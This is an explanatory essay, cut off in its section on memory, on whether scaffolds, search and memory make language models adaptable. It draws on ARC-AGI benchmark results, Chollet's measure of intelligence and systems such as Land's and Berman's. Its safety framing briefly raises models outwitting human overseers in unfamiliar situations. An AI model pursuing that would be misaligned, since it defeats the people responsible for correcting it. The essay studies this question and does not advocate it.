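# Whether scaffolding, search and tool use make adaptable systems out of models that lack fluid intelligence

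## Stored skill, adaptability and the claim in dispute

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text, and usually on many practice problems too, until it can write, translate, program and answer questions. Training sets the model's weights, a long list of numbers that hold what it has learned and stay the same while people use it. So the model approaches each new problem with the skill it already has, plus whatever it can work out on the spot. Researchers disagree about how much it can work out. Some think very little, and that this makes models safer than their exam results suggest. But engineers usually wrap a model in ordinary software that lets it try again, check its work, keep notes and run code. It is an open question whether this software lets the model adapt in ways it otherwise couldn't.

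The vocabulary for this argument comes from psychology. In the early 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell split general intelligence into two abilities. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, and it depends little on schooling or culture. *Crystallized intelligence* is the use of knowledge and procedures already learned. Psychologists test fluid intelligence with abstract pattern puzzles, and crystallized intelligence with things like vocabulary and general information. *Hebb and Cattell*, a history of the theory, quotes Cattell's recollection that Donald Hebb presented a similar pair, called A and B, at the conference where Cattell presented his.

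Cattell's student John Horn explained the difference between crystallized and fluid intelligence with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg, and each of these wears a shoe. Half of the others are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra writes x for the one-legged patients, adds x to 2 × ½(100 − x), and gets 100. A child who has never seen algebra might notice that if half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, they average one shoe each, just like the one-legged patients, so the total is 100. The algebra is crystallized and the child's reasoning is fluid. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell which kind of intelligence produced it, and this causes most of the difficulty in testing AI for fluid intelligence.

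### Two definitions that come apart

In AI, crystallized intelligence is performance that draws on stored knowledge and practised skills, and fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which these are not enough, though the distinction is hard to measure.

The AI researcher François Chollet made the best-known attempt in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill by itself tells you little, because a developer can buy skill at any single task, either by writing knowledge into the program or by feeding it unlimited training data. What matters is how efficiently a system turns what it starts with, and what it then experiences, into new skill. Each task contributes roughly

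skill × GD / (P + E)

to a system's intelligence, and Chollet averages this over a whole range of tasks. He defines the other three terms with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. P is for priors: the share of the shortest solution that the system already contains before it starts. E is experience, the relevant and new information that it picks up during practice. GD is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing when you have both the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice material.

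In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill at a new game. The first has little built-in knowledge (P = 0.1), needs some practice (E = 0.3) and faces a generalization difficulty of GD = 0.6, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. An engineer who knows the game has written half of the solution into the second, so its P is 0.5 and its GD is only 0.2. With the same practice, it scores 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.25. Built-in knowledge lowers the score by increasing the denominator and decreasing the numerator.

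Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. Chollet thought that measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. He also didn't claim that his definition was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on his proposal, ends with doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but agreement that such efficiency is at least a sign of it. I think this conclusion is sensible, even obvious.

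Another definition, which some writers on AI safety prefer, leaves out priors and experience. On this definition, crystallized intelligence is what a system can do with very little computation, such as one pass through its network, and fluid intelligence is what it gains when it can use all its computation to think the problem through. This thinking-gain definition has the advantage that anyone can apply it by running the system both ways and subtracting the first result from the second.

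The Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows how far the two can differ. Its policy network proposes likely moves for a given position. Its developer, DeepMind, first trained this network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through games against itself. A second network estimates who will win from a given position. AlphaGo can play using the policy network alone, but it plays much better with tree search, which simulates promising lines of play, estimates how each turns out, carries the estimates back to the current position, and repeats this many times before choosing a move.

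The networks don't change during the search, so by the thinking-gain definition all of the improvement is fluid intelligence. The improvement is large. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes a rebuild of AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, found that doubling the amount of search still added about 200 Elo points to the final model. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with that advantage wins about three games in four.

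Chollet's definition gives AlphaGo much less credit. For him, the "intelligent system" is whatever produces a skill, and the finished player is only its output, a frozen "skill program". Tree search during a match seems to belong to the output, because it makes the Go player stronger without acquiring skill at any other task. The search also relies on a perfect copy of the rules, which the developers supplied, and training took an enormous number of practice games. The network's structure suits Go too. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that Go's rules are the same all over the board, which matches how that type of network reuses its weights. Chollet remarked in 2019 that, to his knowledge, neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero had found any use outside board games.

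None of this disqualifies search in general. Chollet's own example of an intelligent system is an engine that looks at a puzzle it has never seen and writes a program to solve it, and such an engine may well work by searching. The task is new, and the engine turns a handful of examples into a skill that didn't exist before. His main formula doesn't penalize computation either (he lists such a penalty as a possible addition), so a loop can make thousands of attempts on three examples without lowering its score. The judgment depends on how new the task was, how much experience the loop used, and how much its builders put in.

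### The model and what surrounds it

The *model*, M, is the trained network with its weights fixed. The *scaffold*, H, is the ordinary software around it that controls its inputs, memory and available actions. Many sources from 2026 call the scaffold a harness. The *system*, S = (M, H), is both together. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of a scaffold as prompts, tools, memory, verification routines and control logic. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, acknowledges that the term "scaffolding" is fuzzy, but says code that alters the model's internals, for example by training it further, doesn't usually count. The definition in *Self-Harness* (2026) makes the same distinction.

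A *checker* is anything the system can use to find out whether an attempt is right, such as a software test, a worked example, a score, or a game's response to a move.

With these parts the basic loop has four steps: propose, act, observe, revise. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The model proposes a change. The scaffold applies it and runs the tests. It collects the error messages, adds them to the description of the task, and calls the model again for a revised change. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, slightly simplified, attempt number k is a draw

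yₖ ~ π(· | x, Φ(yₖ₋₁, R(yₖ₋₁)); h)

where π is the model, x the task, h the scaffold, R the checker's verdict (1 or 0) and Φ a summary of the last attempt and its verdict. Nothing in the formula updates the weights. Anything the system learns along the way has to exist as text, code or files that the scaffold hands back to the model, and if the scaffold drops it, it is gone.

Loops like this one have done well in the puzzle contests described below. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the top systems of 2025 proposed candidate solutions, checked them and tried again, and one theme of that year's contest was that "refinement is intelligence". Taken literally, that would settle the dispute in favour of scaffolding.

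The border between M and H also moves, because an ability that first comes from the harness can later be built into the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, began as a harness that outside researchers put around GPT-3. OpenAI later built the idea into its model o1.

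### The claim

The disputed argument is that language models have a great deal of crystallized intelligence but little fluid intelligence. This limits the harm they can do, since outwitting human overseers in unfamiliar situations probably takes good general reasoning. But the scaffold may supply the adaptability that the model lacks, which would remove the limit without any change to the model.

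People also dispute the premise that the models lack fluid intelligence. In spring 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation thought that models without intermediate reasoning only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have some real fluid intelligence. It thought this ability, unlike human reasoning, was still limited to areas that the training covered well and that offered exact feedback on correctness. Parts of that assessment soon became outdated. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in games that came without instructions. However, it ran inside a scaffold that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps, so the result describes the model and scaffold together, and people on either side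 can cite it.

### The ARC puzzles

Much of the evidence comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) family of tests. Chollet designed ARC in 2019 to apply his definition, and the foundation has since extended it.

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the original version, shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids. Each pair has an input and an output, and the same hidden rule turns each input into its output. In one of Chollet's puzzles the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. In another, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The solver then gets a new input and has to build the output, including its height and width. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and only an exact answer counts. The puzzles use no language. They rely on the solver knowing that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, and understanding small numbers and basic geometry, all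 of which Chollet took to be close to innate in humans.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 and made the rules longer and more layered. People take about 30 seconds on average on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

Every puzzle is unique to prevent memorization, but the foundation now thinks this protection has weakened. A company could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, verify the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, which would leave the model with little to adapt to. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, perhaps by accident. As evidence it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not that it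 had practised its way to the answers. Still, a high score on the grids is weaker evidence of fluid intelligence than it was in 2019.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small games. The foundation's report on its previous contest, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), called this the first major change of format and listed exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the new demands. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and has up to five keys, an undo action and the option of selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. The foundation checked that random play would solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for the easy opening levels.

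ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how 458 members of the public set the human standard, each with a single attempt at games they had never seen. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of twelve finished sp80.

Scoring counts actions and compares them with those of people. The measure is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, and under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* each completed level earns

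level score = min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

The human figure is the upper median among first-time players who finished the level, so with four or five finishers it is the third best. If that person needed 20 actions and the agent took 40, the agent scores (20/40)² = 0.25. With 100 actions it scores 0.04. If it finds a shortcut and takes only 10, its score is capped at 1.15 instead of 4. Each level is weighted by its number, so an agent that finishes only the first four of five levels can't score above 10/15, or 66.7%, for that game. The total score is the average over games.

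Because of the squaring, an agent that wins a whole game but takes twice as many actions as a human on every level scores only 25%. An agent that completes four levels in as many actions as a human and then gets stuck for good scores 66.7%. A low RHAE can therefore mean either that the agent never understood the game or that it understood it slowly.

RHAE doesn't count reasoning steps, tool calls or retries that don't act on the game. That makes it a fair stand-in for E in Chollet's formula, but it ignores computation, so a scaffold can rehearse a plan in code before making a move without penalty.

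The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 has to keep most of the games secret so that prior knowledge of them doesn't affect the results. It has released 25 as a public set. It holds back 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through their companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and another 55 fully private games for its competition. The public games are easier, and the foundation deliberately made the private ones unlike them. Public and semi-private scores are therefore not directly comparable, although both may be reported as a percentage on ARC-AGI-3. Even the secret games have deterministic mechanics and closed goals, which most work outside a game does not.

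### Where a gain can come from

When a model fails a set of tasks and then passes many of them inside a scaffold, three explanations are possible, and they have different consequences for the safety argument.

*Elicitation* means that the model already had the ability and the scaffold brought it out. If a single call solves a task one time in ten, twenty independent attempts with a reliable checker will solve it with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, about 88%. Each correct answer still comes from one ordinary call. If elicitation explains a scaffold's gains, single calls should sometimes succeed, and repeated independent attempts should do about as well as a more elaborate loop with the same budget. For that reason Wang and colleagues insist on matched budgets. In their experiments, automatically revising the scaffold did not beat plain repeated attempts on command-line tasks, but it did help on ARC-AGI-3.

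*Composition* means that the ability arises from the loop and no single call has it. In the games, for example, a door may open only after the player has touched a certain tile, which the player can learn only by acting. A loop that composes should beat the same number of independent attempts, and should lose that advantage when someone withholds the checker's reports and changes nothing else. A model that answers only once can't play an interactive game at all, so the right baseline there is the simplest loop that passes observations back. Otherwise every scaffold gets credit for merely letting the model see the board.

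*Design-time knowledge* is the part of a solution that people, or a stronger model, worked out beforehand and put into the scaffold. Chollet's example is an engineer who solves an IQ test item and writes the solution down as a program, where "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". He distinguishes system-centric generalization, which is success on tasks new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, which is success on tasks new to both the system and its builders. Only developer-aware generalization excludes the engineer's contribution. Held-out tasks, which played no part in building or tuning the system, are the practical way to test for it.

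The ARC Prize Foundation made the point by releasing a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game. The foundation concluded that gains from engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But it says the researchers targeted three other games, so the example looks more like partial transfer than no transfer.

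A real gain can mix all three, and one experiment will rarely separate them. If a scaffold designed with human steering beats those that the same model builds for itself, people have probably contributed something. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that stronger human-steered scaffolds exist for some of the models it covers. People can also contribute through the checker. An ARC grid puzzle comes with worked examples that any solver may use, but a test that an engineer wrote for a particular task already contains part of the answer, because someone had to know what a right answer looks like.

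## Search: proposing many programs and keeping those that pass

In program search, the model writes short programs as guesses at the solution to a grid puzzle. Ordinary software runs them on the puzzle's worked examples, and only programs that reproduce the examples are used on the real question.

### One puzzle, step by step

Suppose Chollet's puzzle in which a red shape moves until it touches a blue one has three worked examples (the details here are invented). The blue shape is three cells to the right of the red one in the first example, five cells to the right in the second, and four cells below in the third.

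The scaffold writes the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and prompts the model for a Python function that turns each input into its output. It sends the same prompt many times, and the answers differ because the model generates text partly at random. The scaffold then runs each function on all three inputs. One function moves the red shape three cells to the right, which is correct only for the first input. Another slides the red shape to the right until it meets something blue, which is correct for two of the three.

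The scaffold now sends this second function back to the model for revision, along with the grid it produced for the third example and the correct grid. The blue shape was underneath in that example, so the model may write a function that finds the blue shape first and then moves towards it. That function passes all three examples, so the scaffold keeps it and continues searching until it runs out of budget or has enough functions that pass.

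The scaffold then runs every surviving program on the test input. Their outputs often differ, because rules that give the same results on three examples can give different results on a fourth. If the test grid has two blue shapes, some programs will move an object towards the nearest one and others towards whichever comes first when scanning from the top left. The scaffold counts how many programs produce each output grid and submits the two most common, since ARC allows two attempts per test input.

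### Blind search and guided search

People searched for programs to solve ARC tasks before language models could write them well. The best entries in the first public contest, held on the competition site Kaggle in 2020, tried chains of operations from a hand-written library of grid operations, kept the chains that reproduced the examples and applied them to the test input (Land, 2026, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*).

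The number of chains this blind enumeration has to test grows exponentially with their length. With 100 operations there are a million chains of three steps and ten billion chains of five. A computer that tests a million chains a second would get through the five-step chains in under three hours, but the seven-step chains would take about three years. By Land's account, scores improved only gradually for several years. The operations were also design-time knowledge, since someone had to choose them by looking at ARC puzzles. When the foundation built ARC-AGI-2, it removed or redesigned puzzles that were too easy to solve by brute force.

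A language model changes the order of the search. Because it was trained on a vast amount of code, it proposes "slide the shape until it touches something" long before the billions of chains that no person would write. The search therefore relies on the model's crystallized intelligence to choose which programs to try, and on the examples to check which ones to keep. It is also limited by what the model tends to propose, so if the model almost never proposes a rule, running it again will rarely help.

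### How many attempts are enough

Let p be the chance that a single program is right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A model with p = 0.001 has a 99.97% chance of writing at least one correct program in N = 8,000 independent attempts. With p = 0.000001, the chance is about 0.8%, and even odds would take some 693,000 attempts. Either model would almost always fail on a single attempt, so one attempt would rarely show the difference between them.

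This also explains why accuracy in the results rises with the logarithm of computation. ARC Prize, commenting on OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, expected this pattern as long as the search has an outside verifier that contains the answer. Suppose p varies enormously across puzzles, with about as many between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on down. Each tenfold increase in N then brings roughly the same number of additional puzzles within reach, so the score rises by about the same amount each time.

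But the worked examples in an ARC puzzle don't contain the answer to the test. They contain only the answers to themselves, and a wrong program can pass them. If a program has chance q of being wrong and passing anyway, then a survivor is right with probability

p / (p + q)

When p = 0.001 and q = 0.0001, a survivor has a 91% chance of being right. When p = 0.000001 and q is the same, the chance is 1%. A million attempts would then give about one right survivor and a hundred wrong ones. N doesn't appear in this formula, so a bigger search produces more survivors, but each is no more likely to be right.

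Voting can solve some of these cases if the wrong programs that pass produce different grids. Ten million attempts would yield about ten right programs, which all produce the same grid, and about a thousand wrong ones. If the wrong ones are spread over 500 different grids, the right answer wins with ten votes against about two for each of the others. But if they all make the same natural mistake, the right answer loses by a thousand votes to ten, and more attempts make that loss more certain.

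### What the systems did

Ryan Greenblatt's system of June 2024 is close to the plain version of this method. According to ARC Prize, he had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle, checked them automatically, and scored 43%. This was on the foundation's open leaderboard for ARC-AGI-1, which allowed commercial models and used 100 semi-private puzzles. By the formula, 2,048 attempts give even odds of finding a right program when each attempt has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being right (p ≈ 0.00034). So on some of the solved puzzles, GPT-4o may have had the right idea only once in several hundred or several thousand tries. Whether a model "has" an ability it shows that rarely is partly a question of definition, but the answer matters to anyone who tests a model with a few questions and concludes that it can't do something.

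Jeremy Berman started from Greenblatt's result and made the search evolutionary. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he wondered whether the models might already have the understanding to solve ARC if someone "poked and prodded" them enough, which is the elicitation hypothesis. His scaffold asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for many Python functions and ranked them first by how many worked examples they reproduced in full, then by how many individual cells they got right. It gave the best ones back to the model as material for the next generation. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that this method scored 53.6% on the same leaderboard, compared with 14% for Sonnet 3.5 "out of the box".

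That is nearly a fourfold gain, with the worked examples as the only check. But the 14% comes from using the model as it is and the 53.6% from a long search, so the comparison can't separate the effect of evolution from the effect of making more attempts. Composition could come in through the second tier of scoring, which the system uses to find failures that are nearly right and build the next generation from them.

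ARC Prize (2025) calls these methods refinement loops, because they turn one program into another step by step, guided by a feedback signal. Its two main examples were Eric Pang's system, which evolves Python programs and builds a library of reusable pieces as it goes, and one by Berman.

Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes replacing Python programs with English instructions. English can express rules that are awkward to code, but a model has to carry out the instructions, so a correct rule can fail its test because the model makes a mistake. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 were close. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, lists Pang's system at 77.1%, and GenAI learner's *English vs. Python* (2025), a podcast summary, gives Berman's as 79.6%.

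The foundation also applies the term "refinement loop" to systems that adjust a network's weights. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 Kaggle contest, scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set by training its network further on each new puzzle's examples. This changes M, so it isn't scaffolding in the sense used here, but one of the smaller entries, CompressARC, bears on what a loop can do by itself. It has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, so it has practically no crystallized intelligence to elicit. It starts from random weights, spends about 20 minutes fitting itself to a single puzzle on an ordinary graphics card, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Part of that score comes from symmetries that its designers built into the network to suit the puzzles.

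Poetiq applied the refinement loop to commercial models on the harder test, ARC-AGI-2. Its open-source scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, which ARC Prize verified, and raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq also ran the system on models from OpenAI and xAI, and presents this as proof that the approach generalizes. These runs suggest that the gain wasn't specific to Gemini, but they don't show that the loop works outside ARC, and ARC Prize said that the refinement scaffolds it was seeing were domain-specific.

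### Johan Land's system

Johan Land, an independent researcher, held the top verified score on ARC-AGI-2 in early February 2026, with 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single models at that time scored about 54%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. Land also published the full logs of his run on the public set, where he scored 76.1%, and counted where the right answers came from and where they were lost.

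His system generates up to 29 candidate answers per test input, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight come from reading the grids as text, ten from looking at them as pictures and eleven from writing code. If the first eight agree, the system stops to save money. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read every candidate's reasoning in one long prompt and pick a first and second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two grids with the most points become the two guesses.

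The public set has 167 test inputs. At least one of the 29 candidates was right for 144 of them (86%). The judges picked a right candidate in 127 of these cases and missed it in 17. In one further case, every candidate was wrong, but a judge combined pieces of several into the correct grid. This is the only clear instance of composition across candidates. In the other 127 successes, the scaffold's job was to produce a correct candidate and recognize it.

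Some of the code candidates may involve composition, since the model could run its own programs and fix them before answering. The semi-private run offers a crude test of how much this mattered, because OpenAI's privacy mode switched off the tools and the model had to submit each program without running it. The score was still only about three points lower than on the public set. The two sets contain different puzzles and many calls to the models failed during the semi-private run, so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't suggest that running and fixing the code accounted for most of the score.

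Land's figures also show that p depends on how the puzzle is represented, not only on the model. One puzzle, whose rule resembles zooming in on a small region, was solved by seven of ten picture candidates, one of eight text candidates and none of the eleven code candidates. Another, which involves following an edge, was solved only by code. Of the 130 inputs for which the system generated all 29 candidates, 15 were solved by only one type of representation. The scaffold can raise p from near zero to above one half by showing the same model the same puzzle in a different form.

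The judges solved seven more inputs than picking the most common answers would have. On one puzzle, twelve candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. The judges recognised that the candidates disagreed only about what happens at the border, and used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. A vote fails when wrong answers cluster like this, as in the arithmetic above.

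The judges still made mistakes. In several of the 17 cases they missed, the test input contained something that the examples hadn't shown. In one, the examples show water flowing straight down, and the test adds walls. Most candidates ignored the walls, and so did the judges. Checking against the examples couldn't catch this error, because a program that ignores walls reproduces every example. These are false passes in the sense of q, and they occur exactly where solving the puzzle requires something new.

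Land dropped refinement after trying two designs. In one, a first pass wrote hints for a second. In the other, a chain of stages identified the objects, then the transformation, then the answer. He found that both made the candidates more alike, which hurts when only a minority of them are right. Both designs revised in response to the model's own judgment, without testing the first stage against the worked examples before the second built on it, whereas Berman's loop revises in response to a checker's results. Land's finding therefore does not necessarily contradict the foundation's praise of refinement loops. He also concedes that he never compared independent and sequential attempts at equal cost.

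Land also reports that telling the models to look for symmetry, rotation or colour changes, or to reason in fixed steps, made results on the hardest puzzles worse, so his final prompt contains almost no guidance on how to think. That counts against the idea that he built the solutions into the system himself. He did tune the mix of candidates on the public evaluation set, but the semi-private puzzles were held out, and the same system scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles he hadn't used in designing it. His tuning can't explain that score, but the models may well have seen ARC-AGI-1 material in training, so it is weaker evidence that the puzzles were new to the system.

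### The objection that the search would be infeasible

All these gains came where p was small but not negligible. One participant in a discussion following a post by the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen argued that scaffolding can never do more than this. Gillen had written that he thought he had been wrong to expect language models to become capable of superhuman research while staying as free of goals as they seemed at the time. A respondent suggested that scaffolds such as Sakana's AI Scientist, which takes a model through the steps of writing a machine-learning paper, might get useful safety research out of models too weak to be dangerous.

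The objector answered that scaffolding can't bring out an ability that the model doesn't already have in some strong sense. If the model is far below human level at research, closing the gap would take an amount of scaffolding that a complexity theorist would call unreasonable. The model needs a different distribution of outputs, meaning a larger p in the terms above.

The respondent replied that scaffolds do change the distribution. Letting a transformer (the type of network behind language models) write out intermediate steps increases what it can compute, and a research agent would surely do worse without literature search. The objector granted both points but called them one-time tricks. From there the two mostly disagreed about research. The objector thought the hard parts were coming up with a hypothesis worth testing and interpreting the results, and that the model must already be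 smart enough to do both. The respondent thought that nearly all research recombines existing ideas, so an agent that reads a great deal and makes many quick attempts could compensate for poor taste, at least in areas with fast and decent signals of success.

The objection is sound for tasks where success can be checked only at the end, but weak for tasks that can be checked along the way. Suppose a solution has 40 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. One attempt at the whole solution succeeds with probability 0.5⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, so repeating independent attempts is hopeless in practice. If a checker instead reports after each step whether it was right, the same model needs two tries per step on average, or 80 in all.

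ARC puzzles lie somewhere between. Counting correct cells gives partial credit, but a program can get nearly every cell right with the wrong rule. Land looked at the inputs for which none of the 29 candidates was right, and many seemed to need a long chain of dependent steps. In one, which he describes as spaceships with particles inside, the solver has to identify the ships, separate the inner from the outer region, find which way each ship points and move the particles to its nose. The models sometimes found parts of such a rule but rarely put them all together. Because the examples check only the final grid, a program with three of the four steps right may look no better than one with none.

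Some failures that look like missing ability are caused only by unreliability, and search fixes those easily. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from June 2024, relays an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that a model with a 5% failure rate per step will usually fail a 15-step task. Its chance of success is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. With a reliable check after each step and a single retry, the failure rate per step falls to 0.25% and the chance of success rises to 96%.

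Another version of the objection, also from 2024, concerns how much computation language models need rather than whether a task is possible for them. It compares them to insertion sort, a simple method that can sort a list of any length but takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the length. Sorting a million items takes on the order of a trillion steps, while a better algorithm such as quicksort takes about 20 million. Insertion sort can still handle a million items, but it eventually becomes too expensive to use. On this view, language models rely too heavily on memorized patterns and do too little efficient learning on the spot, and scaffolding only makes up for this with more computation.

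The costs on ARC-AGI-2 fit this fairly well. Poetiq paid 38 times as much for 23 more points, and Land paid about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 alone for 20 more, while the human panel cost $17 per puzzle and collectively solved all of them. *ARC Prize 2025* makes the same distinction for the grid puzzles, describing the remaining accuracy gap as mostly an engineering problem and the efficiency gap as one that needs new science. But prices fall quickly. Land noted that models released after he submitted had already narrowed his lead at a fraction of the cost, without an outer search. An inefficient method can become affordable long before anyone finds an efficient one, and affordability is enough if the question is what these systems can do.

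### The forecasts of 2024

Soon after Greenblatt's result, Egg Syntax estimated in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* how likely scaffolded models were to reach the prize mark of 85% on the open leaderboard. The estimate was 60% for the next generation of models (GPT-5, Claude 4) using Python and a "for loop", and 75% for the generation after that, with a suggested limit of 10,000 model calls per problem. Egg Syntax gave language models on their own a 10% chance of reaching the mark before scaffolded ones.

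ARC-AGI-1 was the only version at the time, and Land's 94.5% on its semi-private puzzles passes the mark, using GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The budget was enough, since his public run on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles made 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 for 120 puzzles, fewer than 120 each, and most of those calls failed. So the 60% forecast came true, and so did the 75% one, since a later generation can run the same loop. This judgment relies on the models' names because the forecast defined a generation by its growth in computing power, which companies mostly do not disclose.

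This is a less impressive success for scaffolding than it sounds. Land's system uses pictures, judges and models from three companies, which is much more than Python and a loop, and the simpler evolutionary systems of 2025 stopped short of 80%. The newer models had also learned to reason at length before answering. The forecast didn't separate this from scaling, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the loop. Berman reported that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 "handily" beat Berman's record of 53.6% two weeks after it was set. The 10% looks too low in hindsight, although its grade depends on whether a model that searches privately through its own reasoning still counts as being on its own.

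Nobody has met the contest's official standard, which *ARC Prize 2025* set at 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles within Kaggle's limits on computation. The winning entry scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, so the Grand Prize went unclaimed.

Egg Syntax later considered the underlying question answered. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the introduction to a series that began with the 2024 essay, gives an 85% probability that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research, and 80% that they will do most cognitive tasks as well as most people, provided that a shortage of data or computing power doesn't hold back progress. The reasons it gives are the performance of newer models and an experiment in which models did research in invented toy domains, unreliably but with some success. Scaffolding was a good part of the argument in June 2024 but has little place among these reasons.

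## Memory: what the system carries from one step to the next

Searching for a grid puzzle's rule takes almost no memory. Each attempt can start from the same worked examples, and the scaffold only has to keep the programs that pass. A game without instructions requires more memory, because the player discovers the rules a piece at a time and still needs at move 200 what it learned at move 5.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the same input at move 5 and at move 200 will produce the same range of answers, whatever has happened in between. The system can learn only by changing that input, and researchers call the model's use of such new information in-context learning. The input has a maximum length, called the context window, so the scaffold eventually has to choose what to keep and in what form.

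### Retained reasoning

A reasoning model writes private reasoning before its visible reply. At the next step, the scaffold can return that reasoning to the model with the rest of the conversation, or leave the reasoning out. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI trains its models with the reasoning kept in the conversation and runs its own products the same way.

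Dropping the reasoning doesn't lose any information about the game as long as the moves and screens it was based on are still in the input. But the model then has to work everything out again on every move, and it may not reach the same conclusion each time. Suppose a model finds the right theory of a game in 70% of its attempts. If it starts from scratch on every move, the chance that it acts on the right theory ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, compared with 70% if it keeps its first theory.

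The drawback of keeping it is that a wrong theory stays too. In this example that happens 30% of the time, and the model will keep acting on the theory until something in the game makes it reconsider.

A model may keep changing its theory of a task because its scaffold discards its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in spring 2026, draws on 160 replays and reasoning traces. In the game ar25, where objects move as mirror images, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, guessing Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing its observations into a theory at all. That may be true, but OpenAI later pointed out that the official scaffold had discarded its models' reasoning after each move, which would probably cause similar behavior.

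### Compaction

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the simplest remedy is a rolling window, which deletes the oldest messages. Compaction instead replaces the history with a shorter summary or state.

The official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, as OpenAI described it, used a rolling window that deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the window holds about 42 screens, which is very short for these games. In the game ar25, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 discovered only at step 227 that it could move the axis of the mirror. If the window was the same in that run, the scaffold had probably deleted the screens from the first level long before then.

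The model can work out dropped reasoning again, but it can recover deleted screens only by repeating the moves that produced them. RHAE, the score that compares the agent's actions with a human's, penalizes every repeated move.

Compaction avoids this only if the summary contains the right things, and whoever writes it has to guess what will matter later. Users of coding agents complain that an agent will sometimes undo an improvement they worked out together, because the summary recorded the change but not the reason for it. Losses also accumulate over repeated rounds. If each round preserves a given fact with probability 0.9, the fact has a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds.

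### Notes the model writes itself

The model can also decide what to carry forward. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation told each model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so the model could use its reply to keep notes.

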